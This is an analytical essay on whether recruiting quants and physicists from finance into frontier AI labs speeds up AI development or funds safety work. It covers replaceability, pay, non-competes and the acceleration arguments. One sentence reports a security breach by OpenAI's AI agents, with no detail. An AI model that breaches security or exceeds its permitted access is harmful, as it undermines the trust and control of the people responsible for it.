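# Hiring from finance into AI labs: effects on the pace of AI and on funding for safety work

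## The question and the ideas it rests on

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models. They recruit physicists, mathematicians and traders, many of whom could otherwise work at a hedge fund or trading firm. People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI disagree about the effects of this recruiting. Some think it speeds up a technology that is already advancing too fast. Others answer that the labs would have found the staff anyway, or that the recruits' safety research or donations do enough good to make up for the harm.

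Suppose a physicist who has just finished her doctorate has two job offers. A trading firm wants her as a quant, someone who uses mathematics and code to trade, and a frontier lab wants her to help train language models. If she picks the lab, AI may gain a researcher and finance may lose one, depending on who else the lab could have hired and what that person does instead. The overall effect also depends on what she works on at the lab and what she does with her pay.

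Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a nearly identical case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. Patel asked whether it concerned him that people who would have gone from physics into finance were going into AI because Anthropic existed, and might later leave to start something of their own. Amodei counted this among the side effects of building frontier models. "At the margin, you're bidding things up," he said. He added that a lot of it would have happened anyway, because machine learning now attracts physicists as finance did twenty years earlier, but that some of it would not have. He did not estimate how much.

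### Why a trading firm and a lab want the same person

The two jobs are more alike than the two industries. In its job advert *Quantitative Researcher*, the trading firm Jane Street asks for experience in experiment design, dataset generation and model building, and tells applicants that many of its staff had never thought about finance before they joined. A day's work there may include debugging a training run spread over many machines. Anthropic's advert *Research Engineer, Pre-training* is for work on the stage of training in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The lab wants someone to design, run and analyse experiments and to scale training jobs to thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing. In either job, the physicist would look for weak patterns in large amounts of messy data and try not to mistake noise for a real pattern.

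Trading firms and AI labs also both need fast code, because traders lose money when orders arrive late and labs lose users when chatbots answer slowly. An August 2025 Bloomberg article, carried by Advisor Perspectives, lists quants' skill at reducing these delays as one reason AI companies try to hire them. Anthropic itself cited their "rigorous analytical thinking and empirical research methods".

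Physicists have been at Anthropic from the start. Amodei told Patel that he, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, all founders, had been physicists, that they hired others they knew, and that the staff might by then include 30 or 40 physicists. Anjney Midha, an investor who interviewed Amodei for *Improving AI* (2023), said that four of the first seven cofounders had physics backgrounds. Amodei's explanation in that interview was that newcomers to a field like biology need years to learn enough to contribute, whereas in a young, fast-moving field a talented generalist can often outperform people with long experience in it. According to Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning.

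If AI research demanded ten years of specialised training, labs could not recruit from finance, and the number of researchers could grow only as fast as universities trained them. *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025) describes the work first-hand. Yao left a physics postdoc at Berkeley for Anthropic in October 2024 and found the research similar to the early study of heat, when Boyle could relate the pressure of a gas to its volume although nobody yet knew what heat was. Large neural networks have no reliable theory either, but systematic experiments still reveal regularities, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI models). A physicist who joined a lab would need a share of its compute for every experiment she ran.

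### What the worry has to assume

Acceleration means bringing forward the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. If the physicist's work lets the field reach some level a day earlier than it otherwise would have, she has accelerated AI by a day. The worry that her hire does harm in this way needs four claims:

1. Without the lab's offer, she would not have worked on AI.
2. Her arrival adds to the total amount of AI research, and does not merely fill a post that someone else would have filled.
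3. More research brings dangerous capability sooner.
4. Sooner is worse.

The effect of hiring someone from finance into an AI lab depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the hire. The offer changes a lot if she would otherwise have spent thirty years pricing options, but very little if a rival lab would have hired her a month later.

The effect of hiring someone depends on her replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if she had not. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, defines it by comparison with the next most likely candidate for the job. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the example of a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. The doctor who would otherwise have had her job would save nine, so she makes a difference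 of one life a week. Similarly, if the lab's runner-up would have done nine-tenths of the physicist's work, the lab gains only the remaining tenth by hiring her.

But her effect on the whole field also depends on what the runner-up does instead. Suppose she does ten units of research a year and he does nine. If he takes the trading job she turned down, her move adds one unit to AI research as a whole. If he joins another lab, in a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, her move adds ten, the same as if nobody had been there to replace her. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, lists this complication among several reasons for caution in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It also points out that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, that the best candidate may be much better than the next,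 and that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". The argument from replaceability shows that her true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller.

MacAskill applies the same reasoning to jobs that people think harmful. In his example, if a graduate named Sophie turns down a job as a petrochemical engineer, someone else will take it, and the world will probably emit about as much carbon dioxide either way. In its early days, 80,000 Hours used replaceability as a partial defence of taking such jobs, but by 2015 it considered that presentation misleadingly simple. The defence is no better for AI than for oil unless someone can show that the next-best candidate is nearly as good and could not get another job in the industry.

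Even a real increase in the number of researchers may not add much research. That depends on the marginal effect, the difference one more hire makes, which can be well above or below the average for everyone already there. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) quotes an anonymous adviser who reasons that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person is an increase of one in 6,000. This calculation assumes that the newcomer's effect is average. If the physicist's lab has more ideas than chips to test them on, her experiments will partly displace a colleague's, and her marginal effect will be lower. If the lab has unused chips because it has too few people, her effect will be higher. 80,000 Hours leans towards the view that labs are short of people, because they pay so much and hire so fast.

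A hire's effect on the pace of AI also depends on the work she does. 80,000 Hours judges that work on larger models, trained with more compute and more data, speeds up AI the most. Fine-tuning a finished model or building a product on it does less, although a good product attracts investment that pays for larger models. Safety roles at the labs, which involve research, policy and oversight meant to lower the chance of a catastrophe, speed up AI the least, but safety work is hard to separate from work that advances AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, began as a way of controlling models and has arguably sped up the whole field by making them more useful.

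People who think getting powerful AI sooner is worse usually argue that it takes time to make powerful systems safe and to prepare for them, and that acceleration leaves less time for both. Some of the labs' own staff now take this argument seriously. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said after a security breach by his company's AI agents that it may be necessary to pace development so that society can adapt. Semafor reported that Anthropic thinks it would be good for the world to have the option of a slowdown or a pause.

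Someone can want the option to slow AI down later without believing that every day of progress now is regrettable. 80,000 Hours describes two ways in which acceleration might lower the risk. First, it could prevent a hardware overhang, in which research slows while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. A later advance would then have far more compute available, and capability could jump faster than anyone can adapt. Second, acceleration could put an unusually responsible lab ahead of careless ones, which helps only if such a lab exists.

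The worry depends on all four claims, so doubts about each one compound. If the physicist had an even chance of ending up in AI research without this lab's offer, and half of what she does there would have happened without her, then on average only a quarter of her work adds to the field. That estimate doesn't yet account for doubts about how much the added work speeds up AI or how bad the speedup is.

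### The money

The claim about funding can hold whether or not the claim about acceleration does. It has three steps. The first is that the lab pays the physicist a salary and gives her shares. The second is that she donates part of what she receives. The third is that some of the donation goes to safety work that would not otherwise have had the money.

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, who can work as a doctor in the developing world for $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 and donate two-thirds of it. She lives on the same amount either way, but her donations can pay for two doctors, one to replace her and one more. Finance was one of the careers he had in mind, so in the older version of this advice, the trading firm's offer was the one that promised donations. The physicist could still follow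 that advice by working as a trader and donating to safety work, without helping to build a frontier model.

The lab's offer therefore adds only the amount by which her gifts from the lab would exceed her gifts from the trading firm. Pay at the two is now close enough that it is not obvious where she would give more. One advantage of the lab is the donation match, an employer's promise to add its own shares or money to what an employee gives. Anthropic matches gifts of shares one for one, up to 25% of the employee's grant.

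MacAskill also argues that donations are much harder to replace than work. If Sophie had turned down the high-paying job, somebody else would have taken it but would probably have given away very little. This is plausible for a trading desk, but less so for a lab that matches donations and whose staff have heard a lot about AI risk, because the runner-up there might also have been a donor. In that case, part of the physicist's giving is as replaceable as her research.

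### Finance, a university or another lab

So far we have assumed that the person a lab hires would otherwise work in finance. She might instead have worked elsewhere, and the effect of hiring her depends on which job she gives up.

At the trading firm she would be furthest from frontier models, but still working in machine learning. Jane Street has tens of thousands of high-end GPUs, and McMurray reports in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* that trading firms train their own language models and that Optiver and Hudson River Trading are building AI labs. Trading firms guard their methods, so little of what she discovered there would be likely to reach the frontier, and no AI lab could have the chips she used. A career in finance might therefore slow the frontier very slightly. The choice would not be final, either. In *A junior partner at electronic trading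 firm G-Research left*, McMurray describes a particle physicist who joined an AI company after a decade at a trading firm.

Physicists more commonly go to a university than into finance. *Physics Doctorates* (Mulvey, 2019) found that about half of new physics PhDs in the classes of 2015 and 2016 took a postdoctoral fellowship. If a physicist hired by an AI lab would otherwise have spent the fellowship on dark matter, the lab gains as much as if she had come from finance, but physics loses her work. She would also have had much less to donate as a postdoc than in finance, so the lab's pay adds more to what she can give.

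If the physicist would otherwise have studied AI at the university, hiring her moves that research to the lab. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracks 42,000 AI researchers through US Census records and finds that those who left academia permanently wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. The data cover many kinds of companies, and patents are a poor guide to labs that keep their best methods secret, but the fall in publishing fits Yao's account that core researchers at frontier labs no longer write papers. The move speeds up AI progress by giving the physicist far more compute than a university could, but also slows it because people outside her lab can no longer learn from her results.

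If her other offer comes from a second frontier lab, the total amount of AI research hardly depends on which she accepts. Yao, for example, moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in September 2025 after a week's break. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the frontier companies as a single ecosystem that hires from the same small pool of researchers. A move within that pool can still change which lab leads, and so how carefully the leading lab behaves. It can also raise pay, which may draw the next physicist away from a trading firm.

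## Who moves between trading firms and AI labs, and for what pay

### The recruiting drive of 2025

In June 2025, about 150 quants met Anthropic employees at a rooftop bar in Manhattan. Some of the hosts had worked at hedge funds, and they urged the quants to apply for jobs. Anthropic planned a similar event in London that August. OpenAI and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also ran recruiting campaigns, according to the Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives. Altman advertised OpenAI's events for quants on X. A recruiter told Hedge Fund Alpha that one of his posts appealed to people who had spent their careers making high-frequency trades nanoseconds faster.

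Anthropic told Bloomberg that quants' skills overlap with those it needs for building "safer and more capable AI systems". That statement doesn't show how recruits would be divided between safety and capabilities work, and some may do neither. Anthropic and Perplexity were selling more to financial companies at the time, and Agustin Lebron, a former Jane Street trader, suspected that many quants who came to "build the machine god" would end up working out how to make people buy things from ads.

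Bloomberg named two people who left Jane Street for Anthropic earlier in 2025, Aron Thomas and Charles Guo. Both said that the excitement of the next big thing had drawn them. Live Data Technologies, which tracks employment, found from LinkedIn announcements and company news that Jane Street and Citadel Securities had lost quants to AI firms over the previous year, but Bloomberg gave no total. Mike Doonan, a recruiter, estimated that AI and software companies' requests for people with a quantitative finance background had risen by 40 to 50% in 12 to 18 months. His estimate doesn't measure hires, and the number of requests could still be small if it rose from a low base.

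People were moving from trading to AI before the campaign. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Noam Brown, one of its leading researchers, are former quants. Trading firms also had plenty of applicants. Citadel received 108,000 applications for its 2025 summer internships, a fifth more than the year before, although that figure is weak evidence about the few candidates both industries most want.

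### What the labs' offers were worth

In 2025, entry-level quants could get base salaries of up to $300,000, plus bonuses. AI companies offered comparable base salaries, with shares instead of bonuses. Perplexity paid a base salary of $200,000 and made up some of the difference in equity. Brown said recruits no longer had to take a pay cut.

AI labs offered quants at high-frequency trading firms $1.5 million to $3 million, including stock, according to press reports in July 2025. In *High-frequency traders who quit for Anthropic might be sitting on $60m+*, McMurray estimated what such a package might be worth in November 2026, when Anthropic was about to list its shares at an expected value of $1.5 trillion. The package would be worth about $29 million to $65 million if the stock was granted at Anthropic's $61.5 billion valuation from around the time of the offers, but only $10 million to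 $22 million if it was granted at the $183 billion valuation the company reached within a few months. By comparison, partners at Jane Street's British arm earned an estimated $55 million each in 2025.

Much of this money is still on paper. Anthropic's stock takes four years to vest, or become the employee's own, so a quant who joined in August 2025 would have earned about a third of the grant by November 2026 if it vested evenly. About 61% of employees' outstanding stock is options, which the holder must pay to turn into shares. Staff can sell up to 10% of their stock at the listing and a further 35% after the first quarterly report. McMurray's method also overstates the gains because it scales the stock by the value of the whole company. Each funding round created new shares, so the share price rose less than the company's value.

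The date of joining matters more than the size of the offer. McMurray also analysed the pay that 45 Anthropic engineers reported between 2023 and 2026 to Levels.fyi, a site where employees post their salaries. At the expected listing value, one year's stock was worth $8.2 million on average, with a median of $4.8 million. The largest gain went to an engineer who reported no previous experience and whose stock for 2023, worth $158,800 at the time, had grown to $54.9 million. Someone who joins now is unlikely to see the same gain, because if Anthropic's value grew again by the factor that took it from $61.5 billion to $1.5 trillion, the company would be worth about $37 trillion.

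Such sums may also change who applies. An unnamed source told Axios that Amodei has expressed concern about new staff coming for the money and not the mission. If this is happening, recent recruits may differ from earlier ones in how much they care about safety and how much they donate.

### How the trading firms responded

Trading firms now offer new recruits very large sums too. Recruiters estimate that most first-year packages for people with PhDs in machine learning fall between $450,000 and $650,000, and that some reach $800,000, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*, which summarises a Bloomberg report of October 2026. Amann (2026), in *The Million-Dollar Talent Wars for 20-Something Math Geniuses*, found that elite firms were agreeing million-dollar deals with new graduates and PhDs. Matt Stabile, a recruiter, told Amann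 that packages close to that size were rare a few years earlier, and that competition grew sharply with OpenAI.

Stabile's account fits Amodei's remark about bidding things up, but the labs may not have caused all of the rise in pay. Trading firms also bid against one another, and they have had more to spend. Jane Street, for example, made a record profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because Bloomberg's $300,000 figure for 2025 covers only base salary, while the 2026 figures cover whole pay packages.

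It is also hard to say which industry now pays newcomers more, because the Anthropic figures are the current value of old stock grants, while the trading firms' figures are first-year pay for new hires. A physicist with both offers in 2026 would be comparing a large, fairly certain sum with shares that have already risen a lot.

Trading firms also compete by offering freedom to do research. Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 PhD students and postdocs, and Hedgeweek's *Qube launches AI research lab to strengthen quant talent pipeline* lists AI, decision-making and complex systems among their subjects. G-Research has funded 36 researchers through a European network for machine learning and supports 43 PhD students at eight British universities. Capital Fund Management, a Paris hedge fund, has set up a machine-learning laboratory whose staff are under no immediate pressure to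 find trading signals.

Davies reports in *Morning Coffee*, a column on the jobs site eFinancialCareers, that trading firms promise "complete academic freedom" and do not expect the work to apply to finance. Davies thinks the firms want to improve their reputations and persuade young researchers that quants can still take part in academic life. If the students publish their AI findings, the trading firms' attempt to compete with the labs will add a little to AI research.

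XTX Markets, JPMorgan, Optiver and Hudson River Trading have built their own AI research groups. The hedge fund Balyasny has started a fellowship for early- and mid-career AI professionals. McMurray (2026), in *Balyasny's new AI fellowship program could get you a job*, describes it as a possible route to a job on a trading desk. Fellows spend a few months with the firm's central AI team, then rotate through its trading teams for three months at a time, building tools for portfolio managers.

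Iain Dunning, who runs AI at Hudson River Trading, has tried to use the labs' growth to recruit their staff. In May 2025 he invited researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic to write to him if they were tired of "overhiring" and "orgchart chaos". McMurray reports that in June 2026 he said the labs had become less of a threat in the market for talent because they had "become big tech". Dunning has an obvious interest in saying so, but SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that analyses career data, also found that the mix of jobs at six frontier labs was becoming more like that at the big technology companies. People in recruiting and human resources made up 9.2% of the labs' staff. It is unclear whether this puts quants off.

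### From labs to finance

Citadel, a hedge fund that manages about $76 billion, is now looking to hire researchers from AI organisations including Google DeepMind. Its quantitative investing arm has about 180 employees and plans to grow by at least a tenth over the next year, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel targets AI researchers in quant team expansion push*. Growth of a tenth would add about 18 people from all sources, including universities and other funds. Losing a few of their thousands of employees would have little effect on the frontier labs, unless Citadel hired unusually important ones.

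Nataniel Ruiz, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on models that generate images and video, moved to Citadel. McMurray (2026), in *Anthropic hired Goldman Sachs' ex-chief security architect from Google*, speculates that Ruiz may use AI to extract trading information from video. Other former DeepMind scientists have gone to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. In the other direction, several Hudson River Trading employees have joined OpenAI, and researchers from Two Sigma have joined Anthropic.

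Hudson River Trading has also hired from OpenAI. Anthony Forte, a mechanical engineer, joined the firm in November 2026 after nearly two years at OpenAI. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading hires former D.E. Shaw researcher from OpenAI* places him in a team that builds specialised hardware, and one of his patents concerns a ring that makes chips more durable. His departure does not offset the arrival of a quant who trains language models. Measuring the net flow of research talent would require knowing what people did before and after they moved, but the press usually covers only the more striking cases.

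### Non-competes and paid leave

Contracts at trading firms often include a non-compete, a clause that bars an employee from joining a competitor for some months after leaving. The firm may pay the employee to stay at home during that time, an arrangement called garden leave. The delay is meant to let the trading strategies the employee knows go out of date. Quant firms have occasionally sued employees who left for rivals.

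A quant who leaves for an AI lab can usually avoid non-compete restrictions. The lab does not compete directly with the trading firm, so a lawsuit is unlikely, and California, where most of the big AI companies are based, largely prohibits non-competes. The clauses therefore give labs an unintended advantage, because a quant might have to wait months to join another trading firm but could start at a lab almost at once. Johnny Ho, a founder of Perplexity who used to work at Tower Research Capital, thinks Wall Street has hurt itself with non-competes.

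Moves between labs can be just as quick, as Yao's was. But Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies also use "strict noncompetes" to keep their best researchers. California's law does not protect staff at DeepMind's headquarters in London. Moving to a hedge fund could be easier for them because it is not a competitor, which may be one reason so many of the known moves into finance start at DeepMind.

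A physicist who has just finished her doctorate is not bound by a non-compete. If she joins a trading firm and later wants to move to an AI lab, the firm's non-compete will probably not stop her. Labs can therefore recruit people already working in quantitative finance as well as each year's graduates.

### From universities to labs

Many of the people labs hire would never have gone into finance. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese-language article from July 2026, lists academics who left for AI companies that year. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on academic leave. Maissam Barkeshli, a theoretical physicist, joined Anthropic in July. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply in 2026 and that he expected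 most colleagues who had gone on leave to stay in industry.

The main attraction for these academics is compute. Koyejo and Jain were already working on AI. Jain had studied ways of training small open models, whose workings anyone can inspect. Barkeshli's move is closer to the one that worries people, in which a physicist leaves a trading job for an AI lab, but he left a university post.

Labs and technology companies also compete for younger academics. Fortune (2025) reported that by mid-2025, new PhDs in AI were getting offers at levels that companies had traditionally reserved for directors and executives. Professors and department heads at four American universities disagreed about whether such offers were draining people from academic AI research.

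Finance firms, like AI labs, also hire researchers from universities. McMurray (2026) reports in *JPMorgan is hiring high-frequency traders for a new 'AI Markets Lab'* that the bank hired Xi Chen, a New York University professor who works on machine learning and statistics, to lead a new group for fast, automated trading.

### What the counts leave out

There seems to be no public count of how many people at the frontier labs came from finance. The available counts are of people who came from large technology companies. The Information found on LinkedIn that about 630 of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees had once worked at Meta. Axios reports that more than 400 had worked at Apple. Business Insider's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline* reports that about a quarter of OpenAI's hires came from Google, and that nearly half of its hires in the last three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft.

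If four technology companies supplied nearly half of the hires, then finance, universities, start-ups, rival labs and all other sources together supplied only a little more than half. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 employees in 2023 to more than 4,000, so finance could have supplied several hundred people without being the main source. A former quant trader guessed in an online discussion, without numbers to support it, that OpenAI and Anthropic probably have more ex-quants than any trading firm has.

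Career studies have not covered moves between trading firms and AI labs. SignalFire's 2026 report sorts staff at the six labs by job type, not by previous employer. Its 2025 report tracked moves between labs and found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for those labs. Mulvey's survey of physics doctorates covers classes that graduated years before ChatGPT and the labs' recruiting drive.

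A count by previous employer would also depend on how people were classified. David LaBianca spent 12 years at Goldman Sachs and then six at Google before he joined Anthropic as a security engineer in 2026. He would count as a hire from finance only if the count included employers before the most recent one. Forte is also hard to classify, having spent about 17 years at D.E. Shaw Research, which shares a founder with a hedge fund but built a supercomputer for simulating molecules.

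The physicist with two offers would be even harder to find. If she went straight from her doctorate to a lab, her LinkedIn profile would show her university and the lab, but not the trading job she turned down. Researchers would have to survey new recruits about what other offers they had and what they would have done if the lab had not hired them.

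## The case that recruiting from finance speeds up AI

Frontier labs try to build more capable models, and most of their staff help them do it. Researchers and engineers help directly, while salespeople, recruiters and designers help indirectly, because a more successful company can pay for larger models. 80,000 Hours therefore expects the great majority of jobs at a frontier lab to bring powerful AI closer, and thinks this may be the main effect of the work. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, so if they arrive a week sooner, people have a week less to work out how. 80,000 Hours calls this simple argument "very powerful".

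80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up AI until someone has worked out how to build it safely, though it doesn't think the rule settles every case. It makes exceptions for staff who research alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), design safety policies, or protect models from theft. Its view is informed opinion rather than measurement, because it drew on three surveys of people it regards as experts.

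Amodei also thinks more time would help. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called for a slowdown in September. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), he argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But the forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown.

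The harm from a small acceleration depends on how close safety researchers are to a solution when dangerous systems arrive. Losing a few weeks could be decisive if they are almost there. If they are still a decade away, it will probably make no difference unless something else holds the labs back.

### Why it matters that the recruits come from finance

When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic gains roughly what OpenAI loses. Suppose the frontier labs have 5,000 researchers between them. If 100 of them move between labs, the total stays at 5,000, but if the labs hire 100 quants from finance instead, it rises to 5,100.

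A move between labs can also enlarge the field. OpenAI will probably want to replace the researcher it lost, and if it hires a trader, the field gains a person. Hiring a quant, in turn, adds little if it pushes a computer scientist out of the field, so the case for acceleration assumes, as 80,000 Hours does, that labs are short of good people.

### Indirect routes

A recruit from finance can also speed up AI by affecting people she never works with, most immediately through pay. To attract a quant, a lab has to compete with what a trading firm would pay her, and researchers throughout the field can then ask for more. Higher pay draws in students and engineers who would have chosen something else. It also makes hiring harder for organisations that cannot match it. 80,000 Hours points out that government bodies working on AI risk, such as the UK AI Security Institute, already struggle to compete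 with the labs for staff. But a lab that pays more for each researcher has less to spend on other researchers and on chips, so some of the increase makes staff richer without adding any research.

Additional researchers also want more compute. If a lab orders extra chips for them, manufacturers have a reason to expand production, and other labs can buy some of the additional supply. When Patel asked Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast about recruits who would have gone into finance, the first side effect he mentioned was "causing GPUs to exist". Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, similarly argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that labs bought so many GPUs that Nvidia, the main supplier, could not keep up, and that such shortages lead producers to make more. Neither estimated how many chips one more researcher adds. The number could be close to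 zero if labs already buy all the chips they can afford.

A lab with better researchers can make better products, which attract investors. The most debated example is the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, debated the release's effect with a critic in the comments on his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). The critic thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size (2 to 5%) and estimated that the release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks.

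The critic's own estimate was higher, at 8 to 16 weeks, because the critic thought the new money was aimed more directly at general AI than most investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. Both estimates are guesses. By those estimates, a recruit responsible for 1% of ChatGPT's effect would have brought advanced AI forward by between two hours and just over a day.

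Labs may hurry when a competitor gets stronger. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 lab employees, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). When the gaps are this small, a few very good hires could change which lab leads, and the others might cut short their safety tests to catch up. However, 80,000 Hours notes that labs compete for a limited supply of compute, talent and investment, so one lab's gain can slow another. This effect is weaker when a lab hires a quant, because no rival loses a member of staff.

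Finally, people take what they have learned with them when they leave. Patel's question to Amodei was partly about recruits who might later raise money for their own projects, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes how Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo there about the benefits of building larger language models. DeepMind put more resources into them after OpenAI launched GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The memo's effect is hard to separate from that of GPT-3, which any competitor could see. A former quant could spread knowledge in the same way, but little of it would reach another lab if she went back to trading.

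### What the labs' strongest critics argue

Some critics oppose almost all work at frontier labs, including safety work. Several promising software engineers have asked one such critic whether to work at a frontier lab, and the critic always says no. This critic thinks no lab is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment, and that most of the labs' safety work either helps them build larger models or gives them an excuse to. For example, training with human feedback made chatbots easier to sell. Researchers who learn how a model works inside may also learn how to make it more efficient, and engineers who want a more capable model can use a test for dangerous abilities as a target.

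Amodei acknowledged to Patel that alignment and capabilities work are often hard to tell apart. But the examples show only that safety work can speed up AI. The critic's conclusion also depends on the labs' safety research not reducing the risk enough to compensate, and 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research will.

Ellen adds that a lab can change what its employees work on. He had heard secondhand that Google managers were making safety researchers at DeepMind spend some of their time on Gemini, the company's main AI model, but he could not confirm it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try for other jobs.

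Staff can also move the other way. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams advancing the frontier to projects that include alignment. The role a quant accepts is therefore a weak predictor of her work two years later.

Ellen's most detailed argument is historical. In a September 2025 account of Anthropic's leading researchers, he calls them "moderate accelerationists", drawing heavily on Hao's reporting about their time at OpenAI. When Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 chips, Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3, but some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach. Jared Kaplan led the research on scaling laws, which the group published in January 2020. Ellen argues that the publication drew competitors' attention to the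 gains from building larger models.

Demonstrations of progress helped OpenAI attract investment. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last senior figure at Microsoft to doubt the company's first investment in OpenAI, and that a demonstration of an improved GPT-2 in April 2019 persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through. Ellen thinks that if Amodei's group had not scaled up its models so fast, Microsoft might not have invested the $1 billion that helped pay for GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. He guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

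The account of who pushed for larger models is based on Hao's interviews and documents. The claim about years is a judgement about what other companies would have done. Ellen supports it with Hao's finding that Google, which invented the type of neural network GPT-3 used, did not fully commit to large language models until after ChatGPT. Ellen also says he set out to write a case against Anthropic, not a balanced analysis.

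Kaplan's career is the part of this history most relevant to the physicist with two offers, because he was also a physicist who turned to AI, and his work helped change the direction of the field. But he did it when few companies were training large language models. Someone who joins a lab in 2026 has thousands of colleagues and several well-funded competitors working on the same problems. Kaplan's example is a reason to think that a few recruits will have very large effects, but it is little evidence about the typical recruit.

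In *Anthropic employees*, Mikhail Samin addresses people who would refuse to work on capabilities at OpenAI or Google DeepMind but would do it at Anthropic. He writes that dozens of people have taken such jobs because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Samin disagrees. He thinks Anthropic's participation in the race makes a fatal outcome more likely and makes it come sooner. He does not object in the same way to alignment work there.

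Samin's evidence is mainly about Anthropic's conduct. He says that it lobbied against regulation and mostly did not support SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. Ellen says that Anthropic opposed the bill's original form and gave it weak support after amendments. Outsiders can check this part of the argument against the company's public letters, but those letters can't show whether AI would be moving more slowly without Anthropic, and Samin does not estimate the difference.

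One person who replied to Samin argued that about $200 billion goes into capabilities and only $0.1 billion into safety, so a company that adds similar amounts to both speeds up safety by a much larger proportion. Another objected that money may not help much if each advance in alignment has to wait for an earlier one. Even if the first argument is right about Anthropic as a whole, it does little to defend a quant who goes there to train larger models.

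### Some capability work matters less

In its guide, last substantially updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours qualifies its own argument by saying that work on finished models speeds up AI less than work on building larger ones. On this view, a quant who tunes a finished model for banks speeds up AI much less than one who designs the next training run. If Lebron is right that many quants will end up working on ads, the effect of hiring them is smaller still.

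This ranking may be out of date. Rojas lists the Anthropic teams dedicated to pushing the frontier as pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, and much of it happens after the initial training. Inference, which means running a trained model, matters for research as well as for customers because a model learns from its attempts and has to make many of them. Quants who are good at making code run faster could therefore speed up training without working on the initial stage.

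The ranking also covers only direct effects. It is a reason to expect some jobs to speed up AI less, but those jobs could still have an effect, because revenue from a product for banks can pay for larger models.

### Slower now, faster later

The other direct reply is that a delay now could create a hardware overhang, where unused compute builds up and makes progress faster later. Safety researchers would then have less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous.

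The unused stock of compute could grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that OpenAI's stock had been growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, it would grow almost fivefold during a two-year lull in research. But Epoch AI expects growth to slow as the stock gets larger, because each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time it takes to build.

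Christiano has made a related argument that if researchers had not trained models with human feedback, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He gives an example in which making AI look a year more advanced today brings dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because other things, such as building chips and training people, still take time. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If time close to the danger is twice as useful for safety work, the two effects cancel out.

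The result depends entirely on those two numbers. If the world gets back only a quarter of a year, later time has to be four times as useful to make up for the loss. When Christiano made the argument in 2023, he thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, although less harmful than it would have been without this compensation.

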